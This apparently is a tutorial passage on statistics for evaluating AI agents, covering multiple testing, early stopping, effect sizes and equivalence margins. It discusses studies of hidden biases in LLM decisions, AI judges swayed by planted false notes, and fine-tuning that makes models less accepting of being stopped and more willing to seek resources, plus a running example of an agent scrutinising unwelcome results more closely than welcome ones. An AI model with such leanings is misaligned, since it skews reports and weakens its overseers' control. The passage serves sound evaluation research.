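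The number of tests grows quickly when more than the measure varies. Twelve measures, four models, three prompt wordings and two graders give 288 tests, and about 14 would be significant by chance. But not all of these are separate hypotheses. Both graders are meant to measure the same thing, so the researcher should choose one in advance or average their scores. Differences between wordings belong in the standard error, like differences between templates. That leaves 48 tests. If the paper makes a separate claim about each model and reports all four, each model can have its own family of twelve tests. If the main claim is that some models lean, the family is all 48.

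Correcting for a large family of tests requires fewer extra pairs than people tend to expect. A Bonferroni correction over all 288 tests would require about 2,900 pairs, 54% more than a correction over twelve.

The family has to include tests that the researcher ran but did not report. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU and corrected for all 36 possible pairs, even though only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were of interest. This is right because the ranking came from the same data. Three of the eight gaps were not significant.

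No correction helps when readers don't know how many options the researcher tried. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a researcher can change a result by choosing the grader. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompt wordings, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of those with a real effect, at least one combination reversed the effect's direction. Honest researchers who made a reasonable choice among the best models would still reach a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real effect.

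The rates may be lower for scrutiny gaps because pairing cancels some grading errors. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

Choices made after seeing a disappointing result are particularly risky. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a warning from the FDA's draft guidance that such choices can be "influenced by a desire for success". For example, a researcher who rereads the grader's labels only when a gap fails to reach significance is checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones.

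### Stopping early

Testing the data as they arrive is another way to run many tests. A researcher who tests one measure at 0.05 after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

Planned early stopping can still save many runs. Researchers can set a stricter threshold for each early look, or use anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate however often the researcher looks. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) describes such a test for vision models and warns that when pairs within a block depend on one another, the test has to add evidence one whole block at a time. For a scrutiny study, this means adding complete templates at each stage. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that the savings depend on difficulty. A gap near the limit of what the study can detect will usually need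 most of the planned sample.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping with paired tests of many hypotheses. Its method searches automatically for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students (1,500 applications). For each task, a language model read 30 inputs and proposed attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. A second model wrote two versions of each input, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and a third rejected attributes if the two versions also differed in other ways.

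The model under test judged each version once, and the researchers applied McNemar's test. The search dropped an attribute if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of the discordant pairs, because its influence was then visible in the model's reasoning.

Each model faced between 30 and 190 attributes, so the Bonferroni thresholds ran from about 0.0016 down to 0.0003. Testing started with about 200 inputs and took four to six stages. The threshold at each stage followed a rule based on work by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming:

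threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

Here *t* is the share of inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the normal value that matches the final threshold. If the final threshold is 0.001, an attribute needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass after half the inputs. The last stage uses the full 0.001, so the early checks raise the false-alarm rate slightly, though the increase is tiny when they come well before the end.

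The search also stopped testing an attribute when its simulated chance of reaching significance was below 1%. This cannot create false alarms, because the Bonferroni divisor still counted those attributes. Together the two rules cut the number of pairs per attribute by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from an estimated $7,500 to $5,000.

The search found 52 effects, which averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The search applied the Bonferroni correction separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all 21 could be as high as 66%. But the expected number of false alarms is at most about one, which is small compared with the 52 effects found.

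The paper reports that only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which seems to undermine these results. All 52 passed thresholds far stricter than 0.05, so 95% intervals that match the tests should exclude zero for all of them.

The appendix on confidence intervals explains the discrepancy. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which assumes two independent samples and so ignores the pairing. For the model QwQ-32B, adding Spanish to a résumé raised the interview rate by 4.0 points, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and a published interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a paired interval would run from roughly 2.4 to 5.6 points. The 67% is a result of using the wrong formula and is no reason to doubt the other 17 effects, although the paper treats it as confirmation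 that most of the effects are significant.

The more serious limit is what the search misses. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task five times with Gemma 3 12B. They found a gender effect every time and effects of English proficiency and formal tone four times, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. The effects never changed direction between repetitions. This is the pattern to expect when real effects are close to the detection limit. By their calculation, the minimum detectable effect was 4 to 5 points at typical sample sizes, which is larger than the average effect they found. (The calculation assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant. With 5% discordant and 2,500 pairs, the minimum would be below 2 points, which helps explain how they found effects of 1.5.)

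Failing a strict threshold is also weak evidence that an attribute has no effect. To check the wording of the paired versions, the researchers rewrote them three times for nine hiring attributes and tested Gemma 3 12B on all the résumés. The five attributes that had not been significant in the main study shifted decisions by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 points for the four that had been significant.

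A separate test of Gemma 2 9B shows that the choice of which tests to correct as a family can change the conclusion. The test covered 281 attributes, many of them financial, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.000178. Being female raised loan approvals by 2.2 points (p = 0.003) and being African-American by 1.8 points (p = 0.002), and Arcuschin and colleagues count neither as significant. If the demographic attributes had formed their own family of, say, 30, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have counted both as significant. The absence of demographic effects mostly reflects the low power of a test with such a strict threshold, although the paper calls it a strong negative result.

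### Many conditions that look neutral

Studies that test many conditions often report the share that are significant as their main result. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports this share with and without correction. In the main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. It chooses once with no cue, once with a cue favouring the first group ("I personally would prefer to save" them), and once with the same cue favouring the second. The design covers seven kinds of cue and five model families. The researchers also adapted it to BBQ, a test of social bias, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts.

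The measure of interest is asymmetry, or how far a cue for one group moves the log-odds towards that group, minus how far the matching cue for the other group moves them towards that other group. A model can split its choices evenly without a cue and still be much easier to push one way than the other.

To measure sampling noise, the researchers ran the prompts without cues a second time. The choice rate moved by an average of 1.1 points on triage (the life-saving task), 1.7 on BBQ and 2.5 on DailyDilemmas. The cues moved it by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 points, so noise does not plausibly explain the average shift. Noise would matter more for a small gap, since the repeat run moved the rate by as much as 5.2 points in a single condition.

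They then tested for asymmetry in each condition that looked neutral, meaning that the choice rate without a cue was not detectably different from 50%. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Neutral-looking conditions | Asymmetric at 0.05 | After correction | Expected by chance at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 60 (44.4%) | 58 (43.0%) | 7 |
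| BBQ | 28 | 11 (39.3%) | 8 (28.6%) | 1 |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 13 (8.8%) | 5 (3.4%) | 7 |

Correction barely changes the triage result because Benjamini-Hochberg becomes more lenient as more tests pass. If the 135 conditions are treated as one family, 58 pass and the p-value threshold is 0.021. On DailyDilemmas, only five of 147 pass, so the threshold is 0.0017 and most of the apparent asymmetries disappear. The apparently large fall on BBQ comes from only three of 28 conditions. Even if those 28 were independent, the 95% interval around 28.6% would run from about 15% to 47%, and they aren't, because different cues share the same model and baseline.

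A condition can also look neutral because the test was too weak to detect a lean. Blandfort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only conditions whose 95% interval for the choice rate fell entirely within 45% to 55%. After correction, 42.0% of these were asymmetric on triage and 31.6% on BBQ, so the result does not depend on the looser definition of neutral.

An asymmetry may depend on the wording of the cue, and correcting for the number of tests does not rule this out. The researchers checked this for one cue, the user's stated preference, with ten rewordings and four models. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young 57% of the time. When the user asked it to favour the old, that rose to between 63% and 78% across the original wording and all ten rewordings.

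## Reporting the size of the gap

A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the size of the study, so it cannot show how large the gap is. With the variances of the running example, a measured gap of 0.2 points from 400,000 pairs has a p-value of 0.03, while a gap of 15 points from 40 pairs has a p-value of about 0.1. The 0.2-point gap is significant but probably too small to matter. The 15-point gap could be serious, but 40 pairs are too few to be sure. Extra runs can also make a trivial gap significant. With 400 pairs and 1,000 runs on each version, a gap of 0.2 points would reject the sharp null.

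### Four ways to state the same gap

The table describes the results from the 400 pairs in the running example.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 52.5% − 47.5% | 5 points |
| Odds ratio | (52.5/47.5) ÷ (47.5/52.5) | 1.22 |
| Ratio of discordant pairs | 79 ÷ 59 | 1.34 |
| Standardised difference within pairs | 0.05 ÷ 0.586 | 0.09 |

The odds of a rerun are the probability of a rerun divided by the probability of no rerun, and the odds ratio is the odds on one version divided by the odds on the other. It is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Rerun rates of 52.5% and 47.5% give an odds ratio of 1.22, but the first rate is only 11% higher than the second. Ortloff, Grohs and colleagues (2025) found misconceptions in how researchers in computer security and human-computer interaction judge odds ratios and similar measures. For the same gap in percentage points,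 the odds ratio also depends on the starting rate. An increase from 5% to 10% is also a 5-point gap, but its odds ratio is 2.1.

The ratio of discordant pairs can be calculated directly from the McNemar table, but sampling noise adds pairs to both counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1. At temperature 0, about 7% of pairs in the example would be discordant in one direction and 2% in the other, so the ratio would be about 3.5, although the gap would still be 5 points. The ratio also omits the pairs that agreed, so counts of 79 and 59 give the same ratio whether they come from 400 pairs or 40,000.

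The standardised difference within pairs, *d_z*, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that *d_z* has no established benchmarks for small, medium and large effects. One option Lakens offers is to scale down the benchmarks for Cohen's *d*, the standardised difference between separate groups, to 0.14, 0.35 and 0.57.

| Runs on each version | Standard deviation of a difference | *d_z* | On the scaled benchmarks |
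|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 points | 0.09 | Less than small |
| 20 | 16.3 points | 0.31 | Nearly medium |
| No limit | 10.0 points | 0.50 | Nearly large |

The agent and its 5-point gap are the same in every row, and *d_z* differs only because the number of runs does. Researchers therefore cannot compare *d_z* between studies that used different numbers of runs. *d_z* is useful for planning because it measures how easily a particular design can detect the gap. Dividing 2.80 by the unrounded *d_z* and squaring the result gives the 1,078 and 84 pairs from the sample-size formula. Cohen's *d*, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores themselves, changes less (0.10 with one run, 0.17 with 20 or more), but researchers also need to state the number of runs beside it.

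The difference in percentage points is the best default because readers can translate it into consequences. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* recommends judging effects by their consequences or against well-understood benchmarks. Suppose one report in five contains an error that a rerun would reveal, and the agent is no more likely to rerun those reports than others. The agent would miss 105 errors in 1,000 welcome reports and 95 in 1,000 unwelcome ones.

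A report has to give the rates on both versions alongside the difference. If the agent reran 97.5% of unwelcome reports and 92.5% of welcome ones, the gap would again be 5 points and the difference in missed errors again ten. But the agent would miss 15 errors in welcome reports and only 5 in unwelcome ones, so three quarters of the missed errors would favour the welcome conclusion.

The gap in the running example corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 between the version and the decision to rerun. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* describes a reliably estimated correlation of that size as very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential in the not-very-long run. For an agent that reviews thousands of reports, the outcome hardly affects what it does with any one report, but the extra missed errors accumulate on one side.

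For a count, such as the number of commands, the equivalent is the difference in commands, together with the average for each version.

### Weak studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real gap, and when it does detect one, its estimate tends to be too large. Suppose the researcher tests only 100 pairs, with one run on each version. The standard error is 5.9 points, so a measured gap must be at least 11.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the power is about 14%, and any significant estimate is more than twice the true size.

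Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two quantities that describe this problem. The sign error rate (Type S) is the share of significant results that have the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio (Type M) is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For a positive true gap δ and an estimate that follows a normal curve,

sign error rate = Φ(−1.96 − δ/SE) / [Φ(−1.96 − δ/SE) + 1 − Φ(1.96 − δ/SE)]

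where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator is the power, and the numerator is the part of it that comes from significant results in the wrong direction.

| True gap | Pairs, 1 run | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 14% | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 400 | 40% | 5.7 points | 7.8 points | 0.03% |
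| 5 points | 1,078 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points | Almost never |
| 1 point | 100 | 5% | 11.5 points | 13.7 points | 31% |

Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction become a problem when it is below about 10%. A study of 100 pairs with a true gap of 5 points has power between these two levels. Significant results from such a study nearly always have the right direction, but on average they are almost three times as large as the true gap.

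One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015. Other research on sex ratios has generally found differences of around 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a study would exaggerate its size eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong direction.

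The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, because using the measured gap would repeat the mistake of calculating observed power. There is little earlier work on scrutiny gaps. The 52 effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, lending and admissions averaged 3.4 points, which is a reasonable place to start. But those effects had all passed strict significance thresholds, so their average is probably an overestimate too.

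Correcting for many measures increases the exaggeration because an estimate must be larger to reach significance. With 1,078 pairs and a true gap of 5 points, the average significant estimate is 5.6 points for a single test and 6.5 points after a Bonferroni correction for twelve measures.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the case for reporting these two quantities, arguing that they help neither with designing a study nor with interpreting its results. One problem is that a sceptic can always make almost any study look unreliable by assuming a smaller true gap. Gelman has since said that the calculations have rhetorical value. This surprised Lakens (2025, *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*), because the 2014 paper had recommended them both before and after data collection.

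*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* favours reporting the critical effect size. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines this as the smallest effect that can reach significance in a given design. For 100 pairs it is 11.5 points. Calculating it requires no guess about the true gap, and a reader who doubts that gaps above ten points exist can see that any significant estimate from the study must be too large. Every report of a small study should include the critical effect size. The exaggeration ratio is more useful before the study, as a reason to collect more data.

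Neither figure can correct an individual estimate. The exaggeration ratio is an average over many possible studies, so dividing a measured gap of 20 points by 2.9 does not give the true gap.

The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting significant results. If the researcher repeated the study of 100 pairs many times, the average of all the estimates would be 5 points. Publishing the gap on all twelve measures, whatever their p-values, therefore prevents most of the exaggeration.

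### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed it because a test for a difference was not significant. By that standard, testing an agent on fewer pairs would make it more likely to be judged even-handed, because a small test is more likely to miss a real difference.

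Data can show that a gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, but not that it is exactly zero. An equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the gap is above −5 points and the other whether it is below +5 points, each at the 0.05 level. Both must succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

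Combining this with the usual test of a zero gap gives four possible results, as Lakens points out. The table gives an example of each.

| Pairs, 1 run | Measured gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,078 | 5 points | 1.5 to 8.5 | 2.1 to 7.9 | There is a gap, and it may exceed the margin |
| 1,176 | 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Any gap is smaller than the margin |
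| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.9 to 3.1 | 1.0 to 3.0 | There is a gap, and it is smaller than the margin |
| 400 | 5 points | −0.7 to 10.7 | 0.2 to 9.8 | Undetermined |

If the true gap is zero, the number of pairs needed for an equivalence test with 80% power is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.343 / 0.05² ≈ 1,176

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the interval can cross the margin on either side, so each side gets half of the 20% risk of failure. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the requirement to about 4,700 pairs. A small true gap also raises the requirement. If the true gap is 2 points, showing that it is below 5 takes about 2,360 pairs.

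These figures assume that the pairs are unrelated. When pairs share templates, claiming equivalence on new templates within a 5-point margin requires at least 21 templates, compared with 19 for detecting a 5-point gap.

The margin can also be used to test the opposite claim, that a gap is large enough to matter. This is called a minimum-effect test, and it requires the whole interval to lie beyond the margin. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends this test in place of sign error rates. It needs more data than the usual test against zero. Showing that a true gap of 5 points exceeds 2 points takes about 3,000 pairs, compared with 1,078 to show that it exceeds zero.

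### Choosing a margin and defending it

A researcher can make almost any agent pass an equivalence test by choosing a wide enough margin, so the margin needs a justification. Medical trials have used margins for decades, often without justifying them. *Non-inferiority trials* reviewed 168 articles on trials designed to show that a treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Of these articles, 98% stated a margin, but fewer than half justified it. In psychology, *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025) found that researchers sometimes set the smallest effect of interest after collecting the data.

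The most convincing margins come from the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that researchers testing treatments for back pain use a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Nobody can feel a scrutiny gap in this way, so the researcher has to work from its consequences. If there were 1,000 faulty reports on each side, a 5-point gap would mean that the agent missed 50 more on the welcome side. The agent's users can then say whether 50 is acceptable.

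They may not agree. A marketing team might accept 50, while a drug-safety office might accept only 10, which implies a margin of 1 point and about 29,000 pairs. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* makes the same point about medicine, where the smallest important difference varies between patients and clinicians and may be smaller than the trial designer's margin. There is also a conflict of interest, because a company that sells the agent benefits from a wide margin, and the people harmed by missed errors, such as patients, are rarely present when the margin is chosen.

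Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, offers no rule of thumb but suggests a consistency check. If researchers in a field treat a difference of a certain size as noteworthy when they find it, they cannot treat the same difference as unimportant when they want to show equivalence. *Superiority and non-inferiority* goes further and argues that the smallest difference worth detecting and the margin are the same quantity. A researcher who plans a study to detect a 5-point difference because that difference would matter should therefore not use a margin of 8 points.

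Another common approach in medicine is to set the margin relative to a known effect. Axelsson describes a guideline that the margin should be no more than half of the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo, where that advantage is taken as the lower end of its confidence interval. A scrutiny study could do something similar by measuring the gap when the user openly asks the agent to go easy on welcome results, then setting the margin well below that gap.

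When none of this is possible, Lakens proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is at least transparent, but it gives smaller studies wider margins. With 100 pairs and one run on each version, the margin would be about 17 points, so an agent with a serious lean could count as equivalent to an even-handed one.

The instability floor does not justify a margin either. Changes from run to run go in both directions, so they average out over many reports and leave the gap in place. A gap of 5 points can therefore do substantial harm even if the agent's decisions change a third of the time.

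Axelsson also describes two ways a claim of equivalence can mislead even when the margin is sound. In one, each treatment in a series passes a comparison with the one before, but the last is much worse than the first. A developer who shows only that each new version of an agent is within 5 points of the previous one could reach a gap of 20 points after four updates. For a scrutiny gap, this problem is easy to avoid because every version can be compared with zero.

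The other is poor execution, which tends to make treatments look alike, as random grader error does in a scrutiny study. If grader error shrinks differences to 0.85 of their true size, a true gap of 5.5 points would appear as 4.7, just inside the margin. The researcher therefore has to correct the interval before comparing it with the margin.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan measures whether fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes a model's behaviour, using paired comparisons and stating the limits on what they can detect. Each comparison is between two versions of a model on the same question, whereas a scrutiny study compares one model on two versions of a report.

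Each main question set has 30 "stems", each paraphrased six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. One set tests whether the model declines chances to expand its own resources or access, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The score is the percentage of acceptable answers. Kaplan calculates intervals by resampling whole stems, which serves the same purpose as clustering by template.

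Kaplan first checked the method on comparisons with no true difference. Every model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval excluded zero twice for the questions about resources and once for those about being stopped. Chance alone would produce about two such results for each group of questions.

This null test covers sampling noise but not variation in the effect between stems, because both sets of answers come from the same model and the true difference is therefore zero on every stem. An analysis of flipped pairs that ignored templates would pass the same test and could still produce far too many false alarms about the average gap. Resampling whole stems protects Kaplan's intervals against that error, but the null test doesn't show that it does.

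Kaplan then created changes of increasing strength by training models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 5 points lower on the resource questions when 25% of the answers were harmful than when all were correct, 15 points lower at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. This steady decline is good evidence that the score tracks the behaviour it is meant to measure.

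The smallest change that Kaplan could detect with 80% power was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Detecting a 5-point change in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The 3-point figure is lower partly because Qwen with reasoning on gave an acceptable answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for either noise or improvement.

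For each comparison without a detectable change, Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Three results for the resource questions show why this is useful.

| Comparison | Change | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | ±9.2 |
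| Llama, correct answers only against no extra training | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | ±8.6 |

None of the three changes is significant, but only the first result rules out a change of 5 points. The second change is probably real, given the steady decline at higher shares of harmful answers.

Even in the first result, the bound applies only to the setting that Kaplan tested, because the same trained model scored 30 points lower with its reasoning switched off. The bound may also be too tight, since it does not include variation between servers. The comparison used different servers, and scores for the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

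Kaplan acknowledges using 5 points as the reference when planning the experiments but not formally fixing that figure before the measurements. Publishing the bound makes this less serious, because readers can compare it with their own margins. For the 400 pairs in the running example, the bound is ±9.8 points, which almost all readers would find too wide.

The study also contains an example of exaggeration. Kaplan chose the two sets of questions because they had shown the clearest changes in a preliminary run. The drop on the resource questions was about 18 points in that run and 12 points when Kaplan repeated the test with new stems.

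Both of Kaplan's checks would work for a scrutiny study. For the null test, the researcher runs the welcome version twice and analyses one set of runs as though it were unwelcome. For the known-dose test, the researcher tells the agent to rerun the analysis in a random 10% of the unwelcome versions. About half of those would have had a rerun anyway, so the gap should rise by about 5 percentage points.

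### What an average hides

An average can differ from every case that went into it. *Grounded but Not Immune*, the November 2026 study of AI judges that received false notes from a supposed expert, also compared a note claiming that an agent had failed its task with one claiming that it had succeeded. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that each note overturned, across four judges.

| Dataset | Tasks | Note claiming failure | Note claiming success | Difference |
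|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | about 82 | 61% | 34% | +27 points |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 129 | 50% | 18% | +32 points |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 156 | 53% | 14% | +39 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 112 | 28% | 5% | +23 points |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 500 | 21% | 36% | −15 points |

In four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure had more influence. The exception, SWE-Bench-Verified, is the largest dataset and supplies about half of the tasks. Averaging the five differences equally gives 21 points, but weighting them by the number of tasks gives 8.

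The results for individual judges change even more. With all tasks pooled, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to have no lean, since the notes overturned 10% and 12% of its correct verdicts. Without SWE-Bench-Verified, the figures are 29% and 12%. Qwen3-235B's lean reverses, from 23% and 28% to 55% and 24%.

The study rightly reports the results both with and without SWE-Bench-Verified, because leaving out the one dataset that disagrees would make any pattern look consistent. The paper suggests that judges may have seen this well-known benchmark in training, or that its passing tests make a correct "success" verdict hard to overturn, but it did not test either explanation. If the five datasets are treated as a sample from a wider population of tasks, a t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.09. This is suggestive evidence of a general lean towards failure, but there is stronger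 evidence that the lean depends on the type of task.

For the same reason, a researcher who reports a scrutiny gap should plot the gap for every template, with its interval, and label the templates so that readers can look for a pattern.

The plotted gaps will be more spread out than the true gaps because each contains sampling noise. In the running example, with 54 pairs from each template and one run on each version, the measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 7.7 for the true gaps. About a third of templates would appear to lean in the opposite direction, when about a quarter really do. The researcher should therefore also report the estimated standard deviation of the true gaps. In the example, this implies that 95% of templates have true gaps between about −10 and 20 points, and more pairs per template would not narrow that range.

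### A model results paragraph

*Reporting Effect Sizes* recommends that researchers state the direction of a comparison, show its precision and document how they calculated it. For a scrutiny gap, the documentation has to include the number of templates, pairs and runs, because the interval depends on all three. The paragraph below assumes a study with 100 templates, seven pairs per template and two runs per version, with results that match the averages in the running example. It does not need to describe a grader because a log records the reruns.

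> The agent reran the analysis in 735 of 1,400 runs with unwelcome results (52.5%) and 665 of 1,400 runs with welcome results (47.5%). The scrutiny gap (unwelcome minus welcome) was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 8.5 (p = 0.005). The study used 100 templates and 700 flipped pairs, with two runs on each version, for 2,800 runs in total. The interval and p-value come from a t-test on the 100 template averages, and the smallest gap that could have reached significance was 3.5 points. The agent's decision differed between the two runs for 467 of the 1,400 versions (33%). The estimated standard deviation of the true gaps between templates was 7.7 points (95% interval 0 to 12), and the accompanying plot shows all 100 template gaps. The analysis plan, written before the data were collected, named reruns as the primary measure, to be tested at the 0.05 level. The tests of the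 other eleven measures were corrected with Holm's method, and the accompanying table gives all eleven gaps. The plan also set an equivalence margin of 5 points, based on the number of missed errors that users of the agent would accept. The 90% interval runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points, so the study shows that the agent reruns the analysis more often when results are unwelcome, but not whether the gap exceeds that margin.
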